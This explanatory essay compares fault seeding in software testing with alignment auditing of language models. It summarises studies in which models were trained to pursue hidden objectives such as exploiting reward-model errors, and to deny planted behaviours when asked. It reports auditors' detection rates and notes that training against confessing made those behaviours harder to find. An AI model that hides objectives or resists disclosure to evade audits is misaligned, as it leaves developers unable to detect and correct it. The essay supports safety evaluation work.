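Fault seeding uses planted faults to estimate how many real faults testers missed. If they find 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, the estimated total of real faults is 30 · 20/15 = 40, so about ten remain. This estimate is too low if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones. Mutation testing also uses planted faults, but to grade a test suite.

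Researchers plant faults in language models by training them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first taught a model about errors in the reward models that developers use to score replies, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

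Automated auditors have done less well on the hardest version of this task. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent identified a planted objective in about 13% of investigations. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Another agent, which held many conversations with a model and followed up the most suspicious ones, exposed 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, its true detection rate could be between about 35% and 93%.

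How often auditors detect a planted fault depends partly on how researchers planted it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as excessive deference to users. The models were trained not to admit to these behaviours when asked. Auditing agents did better on models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents than on models trained with example conversations. Further training against confessing made the behaviours harder to find.

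Just and colleagues could check how well mutants stand in for real faults because they had a collection of faults that developers had fixed. Testers of language models have no comparable collection of natural faults with known causes. Planted behaviours may be easier to find because researchers often make them consistent and auditors usually know there is something to look for. An unplanned behaviour may be weaker, appear only in rare situations, or be mixed up with useful habits.

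Even a rough estimate of an auditor's detection rate helps a developer decide when to stop testing. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the auditor never raises false alarms. If the auditor detects 70% of such objectives, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 23%. If it detects 13%, the same result lowers the chance only to about 47%, so the developer has learned almost nothing and should improve the auditor before running more tests.
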